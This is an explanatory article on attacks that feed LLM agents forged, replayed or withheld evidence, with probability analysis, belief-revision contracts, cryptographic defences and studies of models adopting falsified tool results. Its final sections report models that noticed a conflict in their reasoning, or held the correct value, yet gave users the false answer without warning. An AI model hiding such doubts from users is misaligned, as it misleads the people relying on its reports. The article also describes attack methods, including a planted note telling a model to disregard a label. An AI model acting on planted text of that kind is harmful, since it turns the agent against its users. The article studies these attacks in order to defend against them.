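# Forged, replayed and withheld evidence in LLM agent systems: attacks and defences

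## How an agent comes to treat outside text as evidence

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web search, a database query or a security scanner. The model learns about the present state of the world from text supplied by those tools, documents or stored notes, and it usually cannot check that text for itself. An adversary can therefore try to mislead the agent by manipulating its evidence instead of the model. The adversary can invent evidence (forgery), present genuine evidence at the wrong time or in the wrong case (replay), or withhold some of it (omission).

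Suspects were doctoring and hiding evidence long before language models existed, a practice forensic examiners call anti-forensics. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) extends two classifications of anti-forensics published in 2006 to investigations in which a language model helps examine seized devices.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, called the "harness", assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting calls,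 and a single user message can lead to hundreds of calls.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives a schema (a description of what the tool does and what inputs it takes) and later a result, but never the tool's code. The model never runs the tool itself. The developer's application runs most tools, and Anthropic's servers run web search and a few others.

In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the application returns a tool's result in a message in the user's role, which contains the identifier of the original request, the content and an optional error flag. In the worked example, the content is the string "15 degrees". None of these fields proves that a weather service produced the number. The model would receive exactly the same text if the application had made the number up or taken it from a week-old cache. The identifier ties the result to a request, but the application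 fills in the identifier too.

Codex sends the conversation history, including earlier tool calls, with every new turn, so a false result from the third step can still be in the prompt at the thirtieth. When the history grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. If a result was labelled with its origin, the shorter list may omit that label.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, leaves Claude to judge how much weight to give such text. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be more sceptical of unreliable websites. This is sensible advice about kinds of source, but it helps only when the text really came from the source named on it, and the model generally cannot tell whether it did.

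### Tool results, retrieved passages and stored records

An evidence item is one piece of outside text that an agent uses to reach a conclusion. Its issuer is the tool, server, person or program that supposedly produced it.

A tool result is the output of a call that the agent has just requested. A retrieved passage comes from a document that somebody wrote earlier, often for other readers, and a search system selected. Stored records are notes that the agent, or another agent, wrote earlier. Agents need them because, as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) explains, a language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the agent writes its progress to a file, database or index and rereads it before each step. An agent that finds "scan completed, no findings" in its own notes cannot remember doing the scan, so the note is its only evidence that the scan took place.

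*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes a formal scheme for deciding when evidence may change an agent's recorded beliefs. In this scheme, an evidence item must have at least five fields: type, payload, provenance, time and signature. The "15 degrees" tool result above has only a type and a payload. An agent would need the other three fields to tell a real reading from an invented or outdated one.

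### From the issuer to the conclusion

Suppose an agent must decide on Thursday whether a software package is safe to install. A scanner examined the package on Monday and issued a "clean" report. On Tuesday researchers disclosed a serious flaw in the package, and on Wednesday the scanner examined it again and issued a "critical flaw" report. The agent is honest, meaning that it follows its task and reasons from what it is shown, without trying to deceive anyone. If it sees Wednesday's report, it will refuse to install the package. An adversary who wants the package installed can invent a clean report, resend Monday's, or hide Wednesday's.

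Each report goes through four stages. The issuer (the scanner) produces it. A channel, which may include network connections, relay servers, files and databases, carries it. A selection step then determines which reports the model receives and how much of each. Finally, the model draws a conclusion from what is in its context.

An adversary at the issuer controls the scanner or the data it works from, so false verdicts go out under the scanner's real name. An adversary on the channel can write new reports, and can edit passing ones, store them for later or drop them. Breitinger and colleagues mention a compromised server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, as one such position. An adversary at the selection step only needs to push Wednesday's report below the cut-off, without altering any report. It can do this by burying the report in more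 material than the model's context can hold, for instance, or by relying on a parser that silently truncates long input.

The selection of what an agent reads deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it can change answers even without an attack. Agent software now often saves a long tool result to a file and gives the model a pointer or a short preview. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using a geochemistry simulator whose reports were up to 846,800 characters long. Some agents received the whole report in the tool result, while others received a table of contents and looked up the lines they wanted. Both groups computed the correct value about as often, but the agents with the table of contents gave it as their answer less often. An instruction that named the report as authoritative restored GPT-5.2 to its full-report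 accuracy, which suggests that the errors came from what the agents consulted and relied on rather than from the simulations.

Any defence has to begin with a trust boundary, the line between components the adversary may control and components the designer assumes to be sound. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for passing signed security information between the parts of an agent system, assumes an adversary who controls everything that arrives from web pages, emails, documents, tool responses and remote agents. The adversary may also have taken over one of the system's own components, including its signing key, but cannot break the hash function, forge a signature without the key, or directly modify the verifier. The design does not trust the language model either, and treats the actions it proposes only as data until a conventional program admits them. Breitinger and colleagues do trust the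 model, but they warn that what it reads can turn it against the system, so the choice makes little practical difference. In the scan example, the scanner is trusted and everything between it and the agent is untrusted.

### Five properties of good evidence

People tend to ask whether an agent's evidence is "reliable" as if that were one question. It is at least five.

| Property | What it requires | How it fails in the scan example |
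|---|---|---|
| Authentic origin | The stated issuer produced or authorised the item | Somebody other than the scanner wrote the clean report |
| Unaltered content | The content is what the issuer sent out | "Critical flaw" became "clean" on the way |
| Freshness with context match | The issuer produced the item recently enough, and for this task, subject and request | Monday's report arrives in answer to Thursday's question, or the report concerns another package |
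| Completeness | Nothing from a defined set of evidence is missing | The agent receives Monday's report without Wednesday's |
| Truth | The content is correct | The scanner missed the flaw |

Alqithami counts an item τ as fresh at time t if 0 ≤ t − Time(τ) ≤ Δ, where Time(τ) is the authenticated time of issue and Δ is the longest acceptable age. The left-hand inequality rejects items dated in the future. A separate condition, context match, binds the item to the current task and instance. Suppose an agent checks reports on Thursday. If Δ is one day, Monday's report fails and Wednesday's passes. If Δ is a week, both pass, and the agent's safety depends on whether it has received the latest report. Choosing Δ is a judgment about how fast the world changes.

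One can check completeness only against a defined set, such as every report that the scanner issued on this package this week. Nobody can check for "all the relevant evidence" because nobody has a list of it.

Forged evidence lacks an authentic origin or has altered content. Alqithami defines it as an item that the system accepts as authentic although it lacks the required origin or authorisation. This includes a clean report written from scratch. It also includes Wednesday's report with its verdict edited, because the edited version lacks the scanner's authorisation.

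Replay leaves an item's origin and content intact but breaks its freshness or its match to the context. The adversary presents a genuine, unaltered item outside the time, case or number of uses it was meant for. The scanner wrote every word of Monday's report, so checking its authorship more carefully will not expose the attack. Replay also works with recent items. An adversary could have the scanner examine a harmless package on Thursday morning, then present that report as if it were about the flawed package.

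Omission breaks completeness. The adversary withholds, delays or selectively forwards evidence, and there may be nothing wrong with any item that does reach the agent. Alqithami points out that omission can lead an agent to wrong conclusions as well as slow it down, because a selection of true reports can strongly favour one side. An adversary can also combine attacks. Resending Monday's report achieves little while the agent can also see Wednesday's, so a competent adversary would hide Wednesday's report and resend Monday's. The next section uses probability to work out how far each attack shifts what an honest agent may conclude.

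Evidence can be false without any of the three. If the scanner misses the flaw, or someone gives it a doctored copy of the package, the resulting report is authentic but false evidence, meaning that it comes from its stated issuer but is wrong. Alqithami separates this case from forgery, which matters in practice because a signature check that catches a forged report will pass this one. Breitinger and colleagues instead put both a fabricated chat log and a real receipt planted to build a false alibi in one category, "modification", because both mislead anyone who takes them at face value. This grouping works well for studying effects on a reader but is less useful for choosing a defence, because proof of origin would expose an invented receipt but not a real one.

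### False claims and planted instructions

Most published work on hostile content in agent systems concerns prompt injection, in which outside text contains an instruction and the model obeys it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a typical example, warns that emails, web pages, documents and tool outputs may contain malicious instructions, and argues that a system should block calls that would send private data to unauthorised destinations. A forged scan report works by giving the agent a false belief about a package. The agent then installs the package as its user asked, without having received a malicious instruction or leaked any data. The subject here is false or misleading claims, and planted instructions are covered only where an attack combines the two.

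Defences against injected instructions may not stop false evidence. Breitinger and colleagues recount that one method, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the developer's instructions, cut the success of injection attacks from over 50% to below 2%. Marking a forged scan report as data does not help, because the agent already uses the report as data. Another method, DataSentinel, flags inputs that hijack a test instruction, so it does not flag an input that contains only a false statement. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information it has no duty to obey, but a model that followed this rule perfectly would still be open to a forged report.

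An examiner who reads "this file has been verified irrelevant" will take it as a claim to check, while a language model may treat it as an order to skip the file. Instructions and data reach the model through one channel, so nobody can tell from the wording alone whether the model will treat a sentence as a claim or an order. Breitinger and colleagues planted a note on a disk image next to two photographs of rhinoceroses. The note stated that the animals were triceratopses and told the reader to disregard the rhinoceros label. Asked whether the case contained pictures classified as rhinos, the model gemma-4-12b answered no and cited the note. It could not look at the photographs, because its tools returned every file as text. This demonstration was a single run and cannot separate the effect of the claim from that of the order. Breitinger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Thornton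 in which planted comments asserting that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

### The cryptographic terms

Most of the defences in later sections use six standard tools. One is the cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always gives 256 bits. Changing one character of a scan report changes its hash completely, and designers assume that nobody can find two different files with the same hash. An agent that has the right hash from a trusted source can therefore detect any edit to the file.

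A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can check the tag but can also make new ones, so an outsider cannot tell from a MAC which key-holder wrote the message. A digital signature avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures.

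A nonce is a value used only once, typically a long random number. The agent sends a nonce with its request, and the scanner includes it in the signed answer. A report signed on Monday cannot contain a number that the agent picked on Thursday, so the agent can detect a replayed report by checking the nonce.

In a hash chain, each record in a log contains the hash of the record before it. Deleting or editing a record in the middle breaks the link that follows. Cutting off the end of the log breaks no links, so a reader needs to get the latest hash from somewhere else to detect a missing final report. A Merkle tree hashes every item, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. Someone who holds the root can use about twenty hashes to confirm that a report belongs to a collection of a million, without downloading the other reports.

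## What an honest agent can conclude under each attack

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a report should move an honest agent that cannot check it. The agent starts with the odds that the package is safe, meaning the probability that it is safe divided by the probability that it is not. It then multiplies those odds by the report's likelihood ratio:

P(this report | package safe) / P(this report | package unsafe)

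Suppose the scanner returns "clean" for 95% of safe packages and 5% of unsafe ones, and "critical flaw" for the rest. A clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19, so an agent that began at even odds ends at 19 to 1, a 95% probability that the package is safe. A "critical flaw" report has a ratio of 1/19 and would lower the same agent's probability to 5%.

The likelihood ratio is convenient because it does not depend on what the agent believed beforehand. Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that one signal is better news than another under every prior belief exactly when its likelihood ratio is higher. A signal that is equally likely whatever the truth has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief. Each attack below pushes the true ratio of a clean report towards 1, while an agent that suspects nothing keeps using 19.

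### Forged reports

Suppose that, with probability f, an adversary controls the channel and delivers a clean report whatever the scanner found. With probability 1 − f the channel is sound and the agent receives the scanner's real verdict. The agent cannot tell which of these is the case, so the likelihood ratio of a clean report becomes

(f + 0.95(1 − f)) / (f + 0.05(1 − f))

At f = 0.1 this ratio is 0.955/0.145, or about 6.6, so the agent that began at even odds should now be 87% confident that the package is safe. The ratio falls almost entirely because the denominator grows. Without forgeries, unsafe packages get clean reports 5% of the time. With them, the rate is 14.5%, and about two-thirds of those clean reports are forged.

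An agent might try to make up the loss by asking for more reports. Suppose it receives n reports through the same channel, all clean, from scans that err independently. The adversary controls either all of these deliveries or none of them, so the ratio for the whole batch is

(f + 0.95ⁿ(1 − f)) / (f + 0.05ⁿ(1 − f))

The numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1. The denominator is at least f, because a forger would deliver n clean reports even if the package were unsafe. The ratio therefore never exceeds 1/f, however many reports arrive.

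| Probability f that an adversary controls the channel | Ratio of one clean report | Ceiling for any number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | none |
| 0.01 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

With f = 0.1, an agent that starts at even odds can never become more than 91% confident. If it installs packages only at 95% confidence, no number of reports through this channel should persuade it to install one. A better scanner does not help much, since even a perfect one only raises the likelihood ratio of a clean report to the ceiling of 10.

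With f still at 0.1, the ratio falls from 8.9 for two clean reports to 6.4 for ten and 1.7 for fifty, rather than climbing steadily towards the ceiling. A real scanner wrongly flags a safe package one time in twenty, so fifty clean reports in a row are a sign that somebody is forging them.

A report through a second channel is much stronger evidence than a second report through the same channel. If an adversary controls each of two channels independently with probability 0.1, one clean report through each gives a combined likelihood ratio of 6.6 × 6.6, or about 43. The ratios can be multiplied only if control of the channels is independent. If both pass through the same server, an adversary who compromises it controls both, so they count as one channel.

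A "critical flaw" report is as strong evidence under this attack as without it, even when it arrives through the suspect channel. This adversary never sends such reports, so any that arrive came from the scanner and still have a ratio of 1/19. The agent can rely on this only if it knows which conclusion the adversary wants, because an adversary who wanted to keep a safe package out would forge flaw reports.

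The hard part in practice is estimating f, which the agent has no good way to measure. Proof of origin helps by making f small, and the table shows roughly how small it has to be. Cutting f from 0.1 to 0.01 restores most of the value of a single report.

### Replayed reports

An adversary who swaps in a genuine report on a harmless package can always deliver a clean verdict, so the calculation is the same as for forgery, except that f is now the probability of a swap.

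An old report about the right package is worth something, but less than a new one. Let s be the share of flaws that became known only after the scan. On Monday the scanner cannot recognise such a flaw, and it returns "clean" as often as it would for a safe package. The ratio of Monday's report on Thursday is therefore

0.95 / (0.95s + 0.05(1 − s))

This is 6.8 if a tenth of flaws surfaced after the scan, 1.9 if half did, and 1 if all of them did. An agent that knows the report's age can apply this discount, using a larger s for an older report. An agent that doesn't check the date will use the undiscounted 19. Even the discounted figure is too high if the adversary replayed Monday's report because Wednesday's was bad.

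Replay can also make an agent count one report twice. Once the agent has read a report, a second copy will have the same content whether the package is safe or not, so the copy has a ratio of 1. An agent that started at even odds and reached 95% after the first report should stay there. If it mistakes the copy for a second scan, it will use 19 × 19 = 361 and reach 99.7%. This mistake is easy to make when one copy arrives as a tool result and the other as a line in the agent's own notes.

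### Withheld reports

An adversary who cannot write a report can still choose which one the agent sees. Suppose the scanner's errors vary from run to run, and the adversary scans the package n times and forwards a single clean report if there is one. The agent then sees a clean report unless every scan found a flaw, and the ratio is

(1 − 0.05ⁿ) / (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

The ratio is 19 for one scan, about 7 for three, 2.5 for ten and 1.6 for twenty. With twenty attempts, even an unsafe package has a 64% chance of producing at least one clean report. That report would be genuine, recent and about the right package. (A scanner that always gives the same verdict on the same file leaves the adversary nothing to choose from.)

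The agent usually does not know n. Suppose it thinks that one scan and twenty scans are equally likely. It should average the chance of seeing a clean report over the two cases, separately for safe and unsafe packages, and then divide the safe average by the unsafe one. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.975/0.346, or about 2.8, so a modest suspicion of heavy selection removes most of a report's value. Averaging the likelihood ratios for the two cases instead would give about 10, which is much too high.

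Milgrom analysed this kind of selection as a "persuasion game". A salesman has N pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them, but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can take in only k of the N pieces, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. A model's context window imposes a similar limit. In the scan example, three clean reports have a ratio of 19³ = 6,859 if they are the only three, and about 13 if they are the best three of twenty. Milgrom suggested treating N as a random number that the buyer cannot verify, but did not explore that case, which is the usual one for an agent.

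### When silence is evidence

Sometimes the adversary forwards nothing. Economists worked out in the 1980s when a buyer can treat a seller's silence as evidence that the product is poor, and their results also apply to an agent waiting for a report.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may stay silent but not lie. A buyer who sees an unlabelled box should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers therefore assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller discloses, and the seller does best by disclosing everything.

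Milgrom reached the same result for the persuasion game without the limit of k. In every sequential equilibrium, where the buyer must act sensibly on any report, even an unexpected one, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. The proof assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but an agent seldom has such a completeness check.

The argument also assumes that buyers know the seller has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In the models that followed, the seller only sometimes has private information. Buyers who hear nothing cannot tell whether the seller is hiding bad news or has no news, so they can no longer infer the worst.

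Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect in the scan example. Suppose a scan took place with probability q, and somebody on the channel forwards clean reports and drops the others. The likelihood ratio of silence is

(1 − 0.95q) / (1 − 0.05q)

If the agent is certain that a scan took place, q = 1 and the ratio is 1/19, so silence is as strong evidence of a flaw as a "critical flaw" report. At q = 0.9 the ratio is about 1/6.6. At q = 0.5 it is 0.54, and an agent that started at 50% drops only to 35%. At q = 0.1 it is 0.91, and silence has almost no effect. If a report is due every Wednesday, a missing report therefore also gives the agent evidence.

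Later events can also expose withholding. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers investors who learn bad news from another source. If the managers then release information showing that the news is less bad than investors feared, investors can tell that the managers had been withholding it. An agent could reason the same way about a package publisher who produces a month-old scan report only after someone else reports a flaw.

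However, an agent can be too sceptical about missing reports. If a network fault loses clean and bad reports equally often, a missing report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the agent should ignore it. An agent that always assumes the worst would also let an adversary block a safe package just by dropping its reports. Grossman's seller never withholds good news in this way, because the seller always wants the sale, but an adversary on an agent's channel might want either outcome.

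### Contracts for changing a belief

These calculations need values for f, s, n and q that an agent rarely has. Language models also do not reliably keep stable, well-calibrated probabilities. Alqithami's scheme instead fixes in advance the rules for revising a belief and has a conventional program enforce them. It mainly addresses peer pressure, in which agents talk one another into a confident wrong answer without new evidence.

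The program, called a router, stores a probability for each hypothesis on a fixed list. A preregistered belief revision contract contains triggers, which are conditions on incoming messages, and an update rule for each. It also contains a priority order for when several triggers apply at once and a fallback for when none does.

In each round, the router collects the evidence items in the incoming messages and discards those that fail a validity check. The check covers an item's format, its signature and any conditions specific to its type, such as whether a deterministic tool gives the same output when rerun. The router then selects the highest-priority trigger that holds and must identify a nonempty set of valid items that satisfies it, called the witness. If the witness passes, the router applies the update rule and logs a certificate naming the trigger and the witness. Otherwise, it applies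 the fallback.

An item's validity does not determine which hypothesis it supports or contradicts, so each valid item also needs a label recording this. For a scanner, a fixed mapping from verdicts to hypotheses can supply the label. For a passage of text, another model has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, and that model can be wrong even when the passage is authentic.

The usual fallback moves every probability slightly towards uniform. With two hypotheses and a mixing weight λ, the new probability is (1 − λ) × old + λ × 0.5. This lowers the agent's confidence without changing which hypothesis is more probable.

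The router has to calculate the new probabilities itself. Alqithami also describes a weaker arrangement in which the router checks only the certificate and the agent supplies its own new belief. Under that arrangement, an agent could cite a valid item and record any number as its new belief.

### One item, counted twice

Alqithami illustrates the scheme with an agent that gives a news claim a 0.6 probability of being true. A peer says that everyone agrees the claim is false, but offers no evidence. No trigger can fire, so the fallback applies with λ = 0.1, and the agent's belief falls to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.59, which still favours the claim being true.

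Next, a peer supplies a valid evidence item that contradicts the claim. The highest-priority trigger fires, and its update rule is

p′ = p / (p + 4(1 − p))

This divides the odds by four, as Bayes' rule would for an item with a likelihood ratio of 1/4. The belief falls from 0.59 to about 0.265, so the agent now thinks the claim is probably false. The certificate records which item justified the change.

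Now suppose the same item arrives again. The trigger fires for any valid item that contradicts the claim, even a repeated one, so the belief falls from 0.265 to about 0.083. A third copy lowers it to about 0.022. Bayes' rule would have left it at 0.265, because the copies add no evidence.

An age limit does not stop an agent from counting the same item more than once, since a recent item can arrive many times before it expires. Alqithami acknowledges the problem and lists three remedies: removing duplicates, using an update rule that gives the same result however often it runs on the same items, or keeping an authenticated ledger of items already used. The problem can arise even without an adversary. In the "flooding" networks analysed in the same paper, every agent forwards all its valid items to its neighbours in every round, so honest peers would deliver the same item repeatedly.

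### What the contracts guarantee against an adversary

Besides forgery, replay and omission, the framework defines two kinds of adversary. A colluding adversary coordinates several agents or validators. An adversary with "no new valid evidence" can send only valid items that were in the system at the start or have already appeared in the run. This restriction is stricter than being unable to forge, because an adversary who is the first to send a genuine signed scan report has forged nothing but has introduced new evidence.

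Theorem 18 concerns a system that starts with no valid evidence items and never gains any. If the router enforces the contracts correctly and the fallback never changes which hypothesis is ahead, talk cannot change any honest agent's leading hypothesis. If the fallback also never raises confidence, talk cannot make an honest agent more certain either.

This rule protects wrong beliefs as firmly as right ones. Alqithami applied it to recorded GPT-4o answers to 3,000 questions from KAIROS, a benchmark of peer pressure among language models. The model was right 72.4% of the time alone and 69.8% after talking with peers and reflecting. With no evidence items available, the contract blocked all 697 answer changes, of which 327 were harmful and 249 beneficial. Accuracy returned to 72.4% because the contract had restored the original answers.

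Theorem 19 concerns forgery. If a forged item passes every check, and the selected update rule leads from the agent's current belief to a false one, the agent ends up with the false belief. This is nearly a tautology, and the proof is a single substitution, but the theorem is useful for identifying what a forger still needs after getting an item accepted. In the news example, one forged contradiction overturns a belief of 0.59. A belief of 0.9 would fall only to 0.69, so the agent would still think the claim true. A second forgery, or a second copy of the first, would lower it to 0.36.

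Rules of this kind limit the size of each update but not the total, which can therefore exceed the ceiling of 1/f. For the scanner described above, a factor of four per report is exactly right when f = 0.2, but all the reports through one channel together should then never count for more than a factor of five. A contract that applies the factor of four to each new report reaches 16 with the second.

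Theorem 22 shows that when an agent that starts with the right answer first goes wrong, at least one of five faults must have occurred. The theorem assumes that every trigger requires valid evidence, that the router rejects empty witnesses and that the fallback keeps the leading hypothesis in place. The examples here are for an agent that correctly believed a package was unsafe and then switched to "safe".

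| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The router did not carry out the specified update | The rule called for a small change, but the software recorded 99% |
| The router accepted a certificate that should have failed | A higher-priority "flaw found" trigger also held, and the router ignored it |
| An accepted item was stale or belonged to another context | The router used Monday's report on Thursday, despite a one-day limit |
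| An accepted item was valid, fresh and relevant, but pointed to the wrong answer | The report was an undetected forgery, or the scanner had missed the flaw |
| The update rule was unsound | An accurate report of the package's file size raised the belief that it was safe |

The faults can overlap, and an auditor cannot always identify them from the log. The auditor must know the truth about the package to recognise a misleading item.

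The table has no separate row for omission. If the adversary hides Wednesday's report and a week-long age limit admits Monday's, the error counts as an item that pointed to the wrong answer. The log does not show that a better report existed. The theorem does not apply if the agent believed from the start that the package was safe and omission only kept it from learning otherwise, because the agent never had the right answer.

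Alqithami partly addresses some of these gaps, for example with a theorem on when replayed items expire, a bound on the chance that several attesters are all compromised, and an untested policy requiring agents to search for counter-evidence. The framework does not guarantee that accepted evidence is true or representative, that the recorded probabilities are well calibrated, or that an initially wrong agent will ever be corrected. It also governs only the belief that the router records, and the model's private reasoning may differ from that belief.

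### Tests with unreliable evidence

In a simulation of 400 trials, Alqithami gave five evidence items from five different issuers to a network of 25 agents. Each item had a 20% chance of carrying the wrong label. The agents multiplied their odds by four for every item, which is the correct ratio at that error rate (0.8/0.2) when the errors are independent. Their accuracy rose from 25.8% to 91.5%.

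When a single shared error could flip all five labels together, final accuracy fell to 84.0%. The five items were then right or wrong as a group, so their combined ratio when they agreed should have been only 4, but the agents used 4⁵ = 1,024. This hurt the agents' probabilities more than their accuracy. The Brier score, here the average squared gap between 1 and the probability assigned to the true answer, more than doubled from 0.07 to 0.16. This is the one-channel problem again, even though the items came from five separate issuers.

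Stricter contracts did not help. Requiring three matching items before an update gave the same final accuracy as requiring one. Requiring all five cut accuracy under independent errors to 51.1%, because a single wrong label blocked the update.

One test used 200 claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims to be checked against research abstracts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, classified each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. It scored 49.0% unaided and 61.5% with retrieved passages. With the same passages, its score dropped to 33.5% when three messages presented as a majority view argued for an opposing answer.

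The contract accepted one of these pressured answers only if a separate checking model classified a passage as supporting it and the answer cited that passage's source. Otherwise it kept the unaided answer. This raised accuracy from 33.5% to 53.0%. Compared with the unaided answers, which were 49.0% accurate, the contract corrected 20 wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong, a gain too small to rule out chance (p = 0.215). The contract also did worse than plain retrieval without pressure, because it kept the unaided answer for 149 of the 200 claims and so lost much of the benefit of the passages.

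Most of the protection came from keeping the original answer by default. When Alqithami kept the same acceptance rule but made the pressured answer the fallback, accuracy fell to 29.5%. The acceptance rule itself was weak, since 20 of the 51 answers it accepted were wrong. The checking model was probably much of the reason. The plan was to use settings at which at least 80% of the model's definite verdicts were correct, but none reached that level, and the chosen setting reached only 56% on the tuning data.

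The SciFact test also included altered items, expired items and items from the wrong context, all built from 108 genuine ones. The contract rejected all of them, and accepted them when the relevant check was switched off. But the check for alterations used a plain hash stored with the item. An adversary who can replace the item can also recompute its hash, so the test did not measure resistance to such an adversary.

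## How often agents accept false tool results

Bayes' rule specifies how much an honest agent should change its beliefs in response to a suspect report. To measure how much language models actually change theirs, researchers give an agent questions with known answers, secretly alter what its tools return, and check whether the false content reaches the final answer. *Tools Fail* (2024) describes an early version of this test that used a broken calculator. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools, changing only the part of each result that was relevant to the answer.

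### Fourteen models and three tools

The first tool was a web search, which agents used to answer 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a question set that records how quickly each answer changes. The agents wrote their own queries and received up to five real search results. Before the agents saw the results, another model rewrote the relevant passages to support a wrong answer chosen in advance. An agent looking up the chancellor of Germany might read that it was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.

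The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate language model that supplied a five-sentence summary of a document. Yang and colleagues replaced one headline claim in each summary with a false one. In the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, for example, the model relied on convolution instead of attention. The agents could not see the original documents.

The third tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. The experimenters scaled every number in its output up or down by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

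The adoption rate is the share of cases in which an agent that saw the planted content repeated it in its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without tools, which here meant at least two correct attempts out of three.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
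| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Across models, adoption in search ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83% for GPT-5.4-nano. With the code executor, it ranged from 5% for Muse-Glimmer-30B to 60% for GPT-5.4-nano. The executor average understates the danger from a careful adversary, who has no reason to flip a number's sign. Agents adopted 56% of the false numbers that kept the right sign but only 15% of those that did not.

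Agents accepted less plausible content less often. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor of Germany, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names, such as "Teslan Fengrave", and impossible numbers or dates 36.9% of the time. Agents may accept an unfamiliar name more easily because it could belong to someone who took office after the model's training ended.

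Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller search test on four stronger models, using 90 of the questions. Adoption rates were 52% for GPT-5.4, 59% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 49% for Grok 4.6. Override rates were between 33% and 40%. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%. Developers have released stronger models since, so these figures may not hold for the best agents of late 2026.

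Errors compound when a task needs two tools. In 54 problems, agents had to look up a literary fact and then use it in a calculation. Average accuracy was above 98% with true results and fell to between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false ones.

### Which adoptions are mistakes

An agent may reason soundly and still repeat a false search result. People give models a search tool because the models' own knowledge goes out of date, and agents accordingly accepted false results more often for fast-changing facts (77%) than for facts that never change (60%).

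The override rate separates reasonable trust from overreliance only imperfectly. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its own answer and a tool contradicts it. If the tool's report has a likelihood ratio of 19, like the scanner's clean report, the odds that the tool's answer is right rise from 1:9 to about 2:1. The model should then switch, even if its original answer was correct. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which the openness to evidence that helps a model correct weak beliefs also leads it to abandon strong, correct ones.

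A correct answer without a tool may also be a lucky guess. In one extension, agents answered four-choice questions about long documents after reading a sub-agent's report, and the override rate was 91.9%. But the models' unaided accuracy was only 40%, and random guessing would get at least two of three attempts right on 16% of such questions, so many of the "overridden" answers were probably guesses.

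Accepting other false results is harder to excuse, such as one that gave the chancellor of Germany as "11", an answer that isn't credible however reliable the search engine is. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tools, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered results.

The arithmetic results are the clearest sign of overreliance. Six models adopted 40% of the false numbers from the code executor. When the user supplied the same numbers in the prompt, the models adopted 1.8%, so they could usually get the right answer despite seeing a wrong one. Part of the difference may be due to the executor prompt, which told agents to use the tool to solve the problem. For search, adoption was similar whether the passages came from the tool (75%) or the user (77%).

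### Doubts that do not reach the user

Yang and colleagues found that 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content from search or the code executor included a warning about that content. Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote most of these warnings, and excluding that model, the figure was 1.5%.

The agents often noticed something was wrong. They tended to make more tool calls when the results were false, especially with the code executor. Two Qwen models expose their full reasoning text, so Yang and colleagues could check it in the runs that ended with a false number from the executor.

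| Model | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning contains the correct value | Answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

In most of these runs, the model's reasoning contained the correct number, but the user received the incorrect one. The conflict figures are somewhat high because they include remarks about rounding and formatting. Mentions of a conflict appeared in at most 15% of comparable runs with two GPT models, but their developer releases only summaries of the reasoning, which could omit such mentions.

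A user who sees only the final answer therefore learns almost nothing from its confident tone. If the model exposes its reasoning, software that reads it would have a better chance of catching the error.

### When later results are honest

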